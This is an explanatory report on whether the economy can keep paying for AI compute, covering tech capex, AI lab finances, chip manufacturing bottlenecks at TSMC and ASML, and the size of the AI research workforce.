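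Spending has continued to beat the forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 to $740 billion on capex that year. Wachter and Wachter had forecast $690 billion for the same four companies. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

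Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data center campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and to have started on another 118. This would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, the investment would be larger than the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications. These figures are projections, and companies could cancel many of the later projects if demand is lower than expected.

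### Who pays

Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capex of the five companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Fitzgerald reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which is the cash left after capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Each of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

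Technology companies now rely more on outside money, including loans from private funds, long leases, and partnerships in which other investors own the data centers. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will then rent the buildings. Such deals let companies spend money before they have earned it, but they also make the buildout depend on how much money investors around the world have available and how much those investors expect AI to earn. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that much of the debt relies on rent from a few tenants and on equipment that may lose value quickly.

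Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. Their results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much their spending depends on future growth.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Commitments to future spending | $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure | about $750 billion for compute |

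Anthropic's figures come from a filing described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI does not publish full accounts, so its figures come from press reports. The revenue is from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*; the loss is from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*; and the commitments are from 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Dina gives a smaller loss of $10.9 billion, which leaves out some costs. The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

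At the third quarter's rate of revenue, Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of sales and OpenAI's about 19 years, though OpenAI's run only to the end of the decade. Neither company could meet its commitments without much higher sales or a lot of outside funding.

Anthropic has had little trouble raising money. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November and was raising another $26 billion in a private sale. Together, these sums exceed a year and a half of its revenue at the third quarter's pace.

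OpenAI's position worsened in the same weeks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It still had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at that rate.

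OpenAI's growth slowed because its newest model disappointed some customers and competitors offered alternatives, not because the economy was too small. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly $118 billion a year, about a tenth of 1 percent of world output, and customers could afford to spend far more. Competition also holds down what developers earn from each customer, the constant a in the formula. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. For now, customers' demand at current prices and their choice of developer limit revenue.

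### How long the share can keep rising

If capex doubles every year while GDP grows by 3 percent, its share of GDP is multiplied by 2/1.03, or 1.94, each year. Starting from 2.4 percent in 2026, it reaches 4.7 percent in 2027, 9 percent in 2028, 18 percent in 2029 and 34 percent in 2030. The table compares this with slower growth.

| Yearly growth in capex | Share of GDP in 2028 | Share of GDP in 2030 | First year in which capex exceeds GDP |
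|---|---|---|---|
| 44%, the estimate for 2027 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 2038 |
| 70%, about the growth in 2025 | 6.5% | 18% | 2034 |
| 100%, about the forecast for 2026 | 9% | 34% | 2032 |

Spending would have to slow long before it reached the whole of GDP. US private fixed investment is about 17.5 percent of GDP. If AI capital spending doubled every year, it alone would match that share in 2029. Americans would then have to stop building almost everything else, consume much less, or borrow heavily from abroad.

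World output is a fairer comparison than US GDP, since the companies sell and build in many countries. It is more than three times as large, but if spending doubles every year, the companies would reach the ceiling less than two years later. The delay is short because the ceiling rises only in proportion to the size of the economy, while spending has been growing exponentially. Even an economy ten times as large would delay reaching the ceiling by only about three and a half years.

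Once spending on compute stops rising as a share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Compute would keep growing, because chips would keep getting better. If spending grew by 3 percent a year and price-performance by 49 percent, its rate since 2023, companies would buy about 53 percent more compute each year. A tenfold increase would then take a little over five years. In 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes a little over two years.

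### How much existing compute the leading labs could still take over

Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they use a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much room they have to do this. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and data centers were running an estimated 12 to 16 million of them. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably over a million. Together with xAI, they had about 20 to 30 percent of the chips in operation. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab probably had about another 15 percent.

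The five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems that choose advertisements and videos used much of the rest. This estimate is rough, especially for Google and Meta, which do not report how they divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses.

Within a few years, frontier developers could run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was tripling. If those rates continue, and OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a 20 percent share and both grow at OpenAI's pace, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. They would reach the limit sooner if other frontier developers grew as quickly.

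Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. According to Epoch AI, fourfold growth a year would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Without that acceleration, it still does not expect progress to stop, since developers can keep training new models and finding better methods with the compute they have.

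Taking compute from other users is also expensive, because many of them hold long contracts. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centers that xAI had built for itself. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which cost far more than compute under long contracts. Anthropic is now developing its own data centers, partly to reduce its dependence on cloud companies.

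Epoch AI made its estimate in May, when Anthropic's revenue had just tripled in a quarter. Anthropic's growth has since slowed and OpenAI's has stalled, so the two may take over the remaining compute more slowly than in the illustration. They would then become dependent on total world spending later, but only because their own compute was growing more slowly.

### Whether AI can enlarge the economy that pays for it

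The ceiling calculation assumes that GDP grows by 3 percent whatever happens in AI. But if AI makes workers more productive or does their work itself, the economy may grow faster, and spending on compute would then help raise the ceiling on later spending.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much growth the companies must be expecting if they are investing sensibly. For the planned spending to break even, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. If more jumps of the same size follow, the addition could reach 58 points according to the paper's summary, or about 40 according to its introduction. AI would make up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy.

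These figures are only as reliable as the companies' judgment, because Wachter and Wachter infer future growth from present spending. Their result therefore can't also serve as evidence that the spending will pay off. Companies overbuild when they are too optimistic, or when each fears that its rivals will get ahead. Estimates that start from the tasks AI can do are much lower. Wachter and Wachter cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. AI has become far more capable since then, so that estimate is probably too low.

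Even very fast economic growth would not sustain the trend for long. If capex doubled every year and AI added 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, capex would reach about 23 percent of GDP that year instead of 34 percent. If AI added 5 points, capex would reach 33 percent. The share would stay constant only if the economy also doubled every year.

AI companies can also earn more without growth in GDP, by taking over work that customers now pay people to do. Wages are more than half of income in many rich countries, so this source of revenue is much larger than the present market for software. Spending on AI could therefore become a larger share of output, but that share would still have a limit. Once spending reached that limit, it could keep growing quickly only if AI made the whole economy grow quickly. That depends on how much physical work AI can do, including building chips and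 power plants.

So far, the evidence that AI adds to economic growth comes mostly from construction. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in US GDP in the year to the end of 2025. That estimate counts what companies spent on building data centers. It doesn't measure how much the AI in them adds to output in the rest of the economy, and only that added output can pay for the next round of investment.

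### Whether the national or the world economy matters

A country's economic output does not determine its share of the world's compute. Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of world output but have received only about 18 percent of new AI compute since 2022. The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, yet none of the five best-resourced developers belongs to a European company.

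The United States has about seven times as much of this compute as China, although its economy is less than twice as large at market exchange rates. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China explain part of the gap, but not Europe's small share. An early lead, large technology companies with spare cash, and investors willing to take big risks probably matter more than GDP.

China also shows that capability does not follow national compute very closely. At the recent growth rate of frontier training compute, a sevenfold disadvantage in compute should put a country about 15 months behind. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and Epoch AI described open models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Chinese developers may use a larger share of their compute for their best models. They can also use methods others have published and train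 on the outputs of stronger models.

The small Chinese lag is evidence that knowledge spreads across borders, but it is weak evidence of how much compute the world as a whole needs. Chinese developers can learn from a frontier that much larger American budgets help to advance. If every developer had as little compute as the Chinese ones, there would be nobody ahead to learn from, so a world with a seventh of the compute might be more than a few months behind ours.

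A small country cannot make up for low total output with high income per person, because a frontier developer needs the same number of chips wherever it is. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts of data centers that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 would cost about $78 billion to build today. That is 16 percent of a year's output for a country that produces $500 billion a year, roughly as much as Norway or Singapore, and about 0.25 percent for the United States.

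Companies from a small economy can still reach the frontier if they sell to the whole world. Klein's list of the six companies that receive most of the money spent on equipment for AI data centers includes TSMC, which is Taiwanese, and Samsung and SK Hynix, which are South Korean. Their home markets could never have paid for their factories. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google pays for its chips with revenue from all over the world. A developer is limited by the total economy of the places where it can find customers and investors, which for American developers includes most of the world outside China.

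Closing borders would therefore reduce the market that pays for each training run. Suppose governments split the world into two equal blocs, each allowing only its own AI. With ε at 0.3, a developer that had served the whole world would do best with 37 percent as much training compute as before. Two developers, one in each bloc, would together use 74 percent as much as the single global developer had, and part of that would go to repeating each other's work.

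## How chip production depends on the size of the market

Most of the money that developers spend on compute ends up with a few chip companies. At several steps in making an AI chip, one to three companies supply almost the whole world, because only a very large market can cover the fixed costs. A smaller economy would have less money to spend on chips, and the chips available might also be worse.

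### From design to finished chip

Nvidia and AMD, both in California, design AI chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centers. All four send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to an Epoch AI study of the supply chain.

The foundry prints circuits one layer at a time onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines (Lahiri, 2026, *ASML's $400 Million Beast Arrives To Power The Next AI Leap*). ASML in turn depends on many specialized companies. It has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

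Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter). The names no longer match any real measurement, but a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. TSMC's newest process in mass production is 2nm. The leading AI chips of 2025 used processes between 3nm and 5nm.

AI processors also need memory that can supply data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The logic dies, which do the calculations, made up 13 to 14 percent.

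A packaging plant then joins the dies and memory stacks on a shared base. The main method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and Intel sells a competing one. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that chip designers have also turned to the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company UMC. A finished chip ships about 16 weeks after the foundry makes its logic dies and about 8 weeks after packaging.

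### Why only a large market can repay the costs

In July 2026 TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing its total commitment there to $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the new money would probably pay for four or more factories, including packaging plants (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That works out to at most about $25 billion per factory.

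Much of this money buys equipment. An ordinary EUV machine costs €170 to €200 million, and the latest type, High-NA, costs about €350 million, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that even TSMC does not plan to use High-NA machines until 2030, when Wei expects the cost to suit mass production.

A factory's cost per wafer depends on how many wafers it makes. For example, a $25 billion factory that made 25,000 wafers a month for five years would make 1.5 million wafers and add about $17,000 to the cost of each. If customers ordered only a tenth as many, it would add about $167,000. Chipmakers in a smaller market can avoid this higher cost by building fewer factories, unless the market is too small to fill even one.

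A new generation of chips or machines is no cheaper to develop if fewer factories are built. ASML's *Financial performance* puts research and development costs at €4.7 billion in 2025, when the company recorded sales of 48 EUV machines. Designing the machines would have cost about as much if ASML had sold only five. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high-volume production.

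More than 20 companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, but most stopped as these costs rose. GlobalFoundries, a large American foundry, abandoned its 7nm process in 2018, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced logic chips. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* describes TSMC as the default choice. New competitors also lack experience. Elon Musk's Terafab project plans to build a chip factory and is discussing a partnership with TSMC, but Wei insists that TSMC must operate any factory they share.

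### Who paid before AI

AI companies did not pay for most of this technology. For decades, personal computers were the main market for advanced processors and memory. Nvidia developed its graphics processors for video games, which repeat the same simple calculations for many points on a screen at once. Neural networks also need huge numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel, so AI researchers could use gaming hardware. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current AI boom, on two gaming cards. High-bandwidth memory also first reached the market in a gaming card, which AMD released in 2015.

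Phones then paid for newer factories. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* gives Apple much of the credit for TSMC's present position. Apple and other phone makers buy new chips in very large numbers every year, which helps TSMC fill a new factory with orders quickly. TSMC began mass production on its 5nm process in 2020, mainly for phones, and Nvidia used a version of that process for the H100 two years later.

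Without these markets, AI developers would have had to pay for several generations of chips before they had much to sell. Demand for AI chips can now fund leading-edge factories on a scale that once took the whole market. Creative Strategies projected that Nvidia would bring TSMC about $33 billion in 2026, or 22 percent of TSMC's revenue, and pass Apple, at $27 billion, as its largest customer. TSMC's total revenue in 2018 was about $34 billion.

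### How much of the output AI now takes

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Few other products need CoWoS or high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies had to wait for suppliers to build more capacity. For logic wafers, they could outbid phone and computer makers for capacity at existing factories.

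These estimates are uncertain because Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from company revenue and guess at details such as how many dies are faulty. The 12 percent also excludes AI chips from other designers, as well as the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centers.

Data centers have become an important source of revenue for TSMC. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, up 41 percent from a year earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of it and smartphones 21 percent. High-performance computing also includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, so AI's share was at most 68 percent.

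A rough estimate puts AI's share of advanced wafers in 2026 at 18 percent, assuming that the total supply grows by 20 percent a year. TSMC expected demand for AI wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82 percent a year, according to the market research firm TrendForce. If AI demand and total supply kept growing at these rates, AI chips would need almost all of the supply by 2030.

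Packaging has grown even faster than demand for AI wafers.

| Date | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| End of 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 |

The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, and those for 2026 and 2028 from AsiaAI.FYI. The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reported in July in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Capacity has grown about ninefold in three years, but if the plans hold, it will only double in the next two.

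Even that growth has not met demand. In July, Wei said packaging was so scarce that it limited the growth of TSMC's customers, and he welcomed Intel's competing method. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that logic wafers were also scarce. By June, TSMC was producing up to 175,000 3nm wafers a month, still too few to meet AI demand. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3nm wafers, 2nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply by September.

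TSMC has changed how it plans capacity as a result. It used to stop expanding a process once it had built the planned capacity. Now, even with 2nm already in mass production, it is still adding several 3nm factories and converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips.

The memory shortage also affects the markets that once paid for AI's hardware. Memory companies make HBM from the same kind of chips that go into phones and computers, so making more HBM leaves fewer chips for other products. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs). He also said that higher component prices were hurting sales of consumer products.

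A shortage can also come from an unexpected surge in demand, so it does not prove that AI has used up all the capacity built for other markets. AI has clearly not used up the capacity for logic wafers, since most of them still go to other products. But AI companies must now compete with Apple and others for those wafers, and they can get more packaging and memory only if suppliers expand.

### How long new capacity takes

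Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these delays would slow the growth of compute. They estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different levels of investment by one AI developer.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
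| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold rise in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster (a group of chips that work together) around 2030. Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

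Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so a $1 trillion project should take only about 1.8 years longer than a $15 billion one. The total delay is about five years because investors get there in several steps. They pay for one project, wait to see how much it earns, and only then pay for a bigger one, which adds waiting time at each step.

This would slow the growth of a developer's total compute before it slowed the growth of its largest training runs. Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing about fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of their compute for training.

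They were also unsure about the size of the effect. At one point they estimated the increase at eight months per tenfold rise instead of a year, and thought four months was also plausible. xAI built its first large data center in 122 days, far faster than usual. Governments or investors could start getting permits before the funding was ready, or pay more to build faster. If investors can predict returns from test results, they do not have to wait for each project to earn money.

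Spending has not slowed so far. Klein reports that six large technology companies had tripled their quarterly capital spending since the start of 2025. That is about a doubling each year, close to the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho used for OpenAI. The comparison is loose because the OpenAI figure is for one developer's compute, not several companies' spending.

The evidence from factories is mixed. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, compared with its usual four or five, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. In October 2026 it announced another 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and said it expects mass production there to start in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, far below the estimate of four to five years. But TSMC already knows how to make 3nm chips, is building on an established site, and probably began planning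 before the announcement. Its second Arizona factory fits the estimate better. TSMC announced it in late 2022 and expects mass production in the third quarter of 2027.

Packaging plants expand faster, since new equipment arrives in seven to nine months or a little more. EUV machines are harder to get. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), but it expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both years (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

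In the call transcript *ASML Holding NV*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026. If the planned increases apply to these machines, ASML could ship about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Newer machines print more wafers per hour, but 30 percent annual growth in shipments is far below the 82 percent growth in AI's demand for wafers. Much of AI's growth would have to come from wafers that now go to other products.

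Some customers already want to order EUV machines for 2029 and 2030, before seeing how today's investments turn out, which weakens one of Edelman and Ho's assumptions. But suppliers have good reason to be careful. Wei explained that each customer's forecast may be honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer expects to win. TSMC therefore checks data center construction before deciding how much to expand. It is too early to judge the 2035 forecast, because the longest delays would appear only in the next few years.

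### Whether an economy a tenth the size could support today's leading edge

Suppose the world economy were a tenth of its present size and spent the same share of its output on chips. It would need about 28,000 advanced wafers a month, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. One factory of the size in the earlier example could make roughly that many, so manufacturing alone would not rule out today's chips, but paying for research would be harder.

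ASML's accounts give an idea of how hard it would be. The table assumes that production and administrative costs shrink with sales, while research costs stay the same.

| ASML (€ billion) | 2025 | With a tenth of the sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 32.7 | 3.3 |
| Production costs | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Research and development | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Selling and administration | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Operating profit | 11.3 | −3.1 |

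ASML would have to charge about 95 percent more to break even. TSMC would need a smaller increase. Its operating expenses, which are mostly for research, were 7.8 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue fell to a tenth and these expenses stayed the same, they would be 78 percent of revenue. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 percent, so at present prices it would have an operating loss of about 12 percent of revenue.

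The calculation of these losses leaves out much of what customers would have to cover. A company that only breaks even can't pay for its next factory. TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on capital investment this year. At a tenth of that rate, it would need about four years to pay for one $25 billion factory. ASML's suppliers, other equipment makers, memory companies and chip designers would also have to raise their prices to cover their own research. Customers would then buy fewer chips, leaving each company with even fewer sales to cover its fixed costs. Research at today's level might therefore never pay for itself.

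Companies could merge to avoid repeating one another's research, as they have done before. A smaller world might have one leading foundry and one memory company instead of three of each. But merging would not help with lithography, because only one company makes EUV machines.

A smaller world could also develop each generation more slowly. If a generation takes three years now, a world with a tenth of the income that spent the same share on development would take 30 years. Spending a larger share would shorten this. TSMC's revenue will be about $176 billion in 2026, or roughly 0.15 percent of world output. An economy a tenth the size would have to spend 1.5 percent of its output to support all of today's TSMC. That would be expensive but possible, since the United States invested about the same share of its output in telecommunications at the peak of the late-1990s boom.

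A world that had always been small seems more likely to be one to four decades behind in chip technology than to be permanently blocked from reaching today's level. TSMC's revenue in 2012 was about $17 billion, a tenth of its present level, and its most advanced chips used a 28nm process. If technology depended only on a foundry's revenue, a world with a tenth of the market would be about 14 years behind. That estimate is probably too low, because TSMC's revenue grew partly through inflation and by taking business from other chipmakers, and because in 2012 it could rely on equipment that a much larger industry had helped pay for. The earlier estimate, based on the growth in chip researchers, was 34 years.

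If the world economy suddenly shrank, chipmakers could keep making current chips as long as ASML and others could afford to maintain the equipment, but new generations of chips would arrive much more slowly.

Missing a few chip generations would harm AI less now than it would have in the past. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to use 25 to 30 percent less power than 2nm at the same speed. If every generation brought the same gain, chips three generations behind would need about 2.4 to 2.9 times as much power for the same calculations. Frontier training compute has recently grown by a larger factor than that in eight months. The older chips would also be larger and therefore more expensive to make.

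## How many people frontier AI research needs

Chipmakers need a large market to recover their costs, but AI developers have so far reached the frontier with few people. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 10,000 employees in 2026, or roughly one in every 800,000 people worldwide. A workforce this small can grow for years even if the world's population does not.

### Counting the researchers

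The table compares the growth of staff with the growth of research papers and spending on compute.

| | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 375 (February 2023) | about 4,500 (March 2026) | 2.2-fold |
| Anthropic staff | 85 (start of 2023) | about 5,300 (September 2026) | 3-fold |
| Papers at five top AI conferences | 2,445 (2017) | 19,800 (2025) | 1.3-fold |
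| Anthropic's compute spending | $433 million (2023) | almost $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | 4-fold |

The 2023 staff figures come from The Information. OpenAI's 2026 figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) reported that they also said the company planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. Anthropic's latest figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's registration filing for its share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted the conference papers, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

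World population grows by less than 1 percent a year, so almost all of the growth in staff comes from people who would otherwise have done something else. Compute has grown even faster than staff. In 2023, Anthropic spent about $1.4 million on compute for each employee it had late that year, and it now spends about $7.5 million per employee. Part of that compute serves customers, so these figures overstate how much each researcher has for experiments.

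None of the staff counts separates researchers from salespeople, lawyers and managers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, had the same problem with headcounts from the data company PitchBook, and assumed that the proportion of researchers stayed constant. If a third to a half of the employees at OpenAI and Anthropic do research, the two companies have 3,000 to 5,000 researchers. Epoch AI also warns that a staff count may be months old by the time a newspaper prints it.

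The number of AI researchers worldwide depends on the definition. *GATE* assumes about 50,000, based on a count of about 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019. A much broader count in The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* includes 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States alone in 2025. Attendance at 16 major AI conferences reached about 101,000 that year, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report*. That total includes online attendees and counts people once for each conference they attended.

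The world therefore has somewhere between 50,000 and several hundred thousand AI researchers. Even half a million would be only one person in 16,000.

### How long recruitment can continue

Jones's estimate of just under 10 million full-time researchers in all fields gives an idea of how much the number of AI researchers could still grow. If there are 50,000 now and their number grows by 30 percent a year, as the number of conference papers has, they will reach 10 million in about 20 years. Starting from 500,000, it will take about 11 years. Papers are only a rough guide to the number of people, since one person can write several and teams have become larger.

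The leading companies cannot keep growing their staff at their current rate for nearly as long. Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024. At that rate, the company would employ 10 million people in less than eight years and match the world's population by about 2041.

Moving people into AI research is a one-time gain. Once the share of people who work on AI stops rising, research effort grows only as fast as the population. AI systems could remove this limit by doing the research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems existed and cost no more to run than today's systems.

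### What other fields lose

AI could quickly absorb all the researchers in a field the size of astronomy. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) counted 59,940 authors in 2025, slightly more than *GATE*'s figure for AI researchers. If all of them switched to AI, its workforce would roughly double, but only once, and astronomy would have no researchers left. The increase would be much smaller relative to broader counts of AI researchers.

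AI companies can attract people from other work because they pay so much. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at an average cost of about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026). That is about 30 times the average salary *GATE* assumes for AI researchers. Some of OpenAI's top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, according to Fortune (2025).

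Such high pay shows that experienced AI researchers are scarce, even though people in general are not. Companies spend much of the money competing for the same few people, which does not enlarge the field. This competition can even reduce the amount of research. Fortune reports that Google DeepMind has stopped some researchers from joining competitors for 6 to 12 months after they leave, while paying them to do nothing.

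Other fields get some of this work back, since a biologist who becomes an AI researcher may still contribute to biology. *Unlocking the Potential of AI Researchers in Scientific Discovery* (2025) examined 20,603 AI-related articles in scientific journals and found that the average number of AI institutions per article rose from 0.16 in 2015 to 0.38 in 2024. These affiliations do not show how much the AI researchers contributed or what they would have discovered in their old fields.

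### Whether a smaller world would lack exceptional people

A small field might still need a large population if progress depends on a few exceptional people. Suppose research ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the world finds and trains everyone with talent. The best 1,000 of 8 billion people would be at least 5.16 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average, while the best 1,000 of 800 million would be at least 4.71 above.

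The smaller world's cutoff only has to be 0.45 standard deviations lower, which is about 7 points on an IQ test where one standard deviation is 15 points. But only about 100 people in the smaller world would reach the larger world's cutoff.

How much this matters depends on how much more the best people achieve. People's output may have a heavier tail than the bell curve, so that extreme values are more common. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, for example, each doubling of output leaves a quarter as many people who can achieve at least that much. The table shows how productive a person at the smaller world's cutoff would be under different assumptions.

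| Assumption about research output | Output at the smaller world's cutoff, compared with the larger world's |
|---|---|
| Doubles with each standard deviation of ability | 73% |
| Rises tenfold with each standard deviation of ability | 35% |
| Follows a power law with an exponent of 3 | 46% |
| Follows a power law with an exponent of 2 | 32% |
| Follows a power law with an exponent of 1 | 10% |

These exponents are illustrative. Research output is hard to measure because several people often work towards the same idea. If the best of them had never been born, another might have found it a year or two later. A smaller world would then find many ideas later, but it would still find them.

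Most talented people also never get the chance to do research. Suppose only one in ten gets the necessary education and opportunity, regardless of ability. Today's 8 billion people then supply only as many top researchers as 800 million would if everyone had that chance, and the cutoff for the best 1,000 is 4.71 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5.16. A world with a tenth of our population could match ours if all its talented people got the chance. If only one in ten did, its cutoff would fall to about 4.2.

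### Finding new Einsteins

Jones calls the search for this missed talent "finding new Einsteins". The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have at least as many. If development there and elsewhere increased the number of researchers three- to sevenfold, as Jones thinks possible, income per person would eventually be 1.4 to 1.9 times as high. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth.

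Rich countries also miss many potential researchers of their own. Women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points to yearly American growth over the next century. Another study he cites found that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors. Girls, children of some races and children in poor neighborhoods have less contact with inventors, even when they do as well in mathematics as other children.

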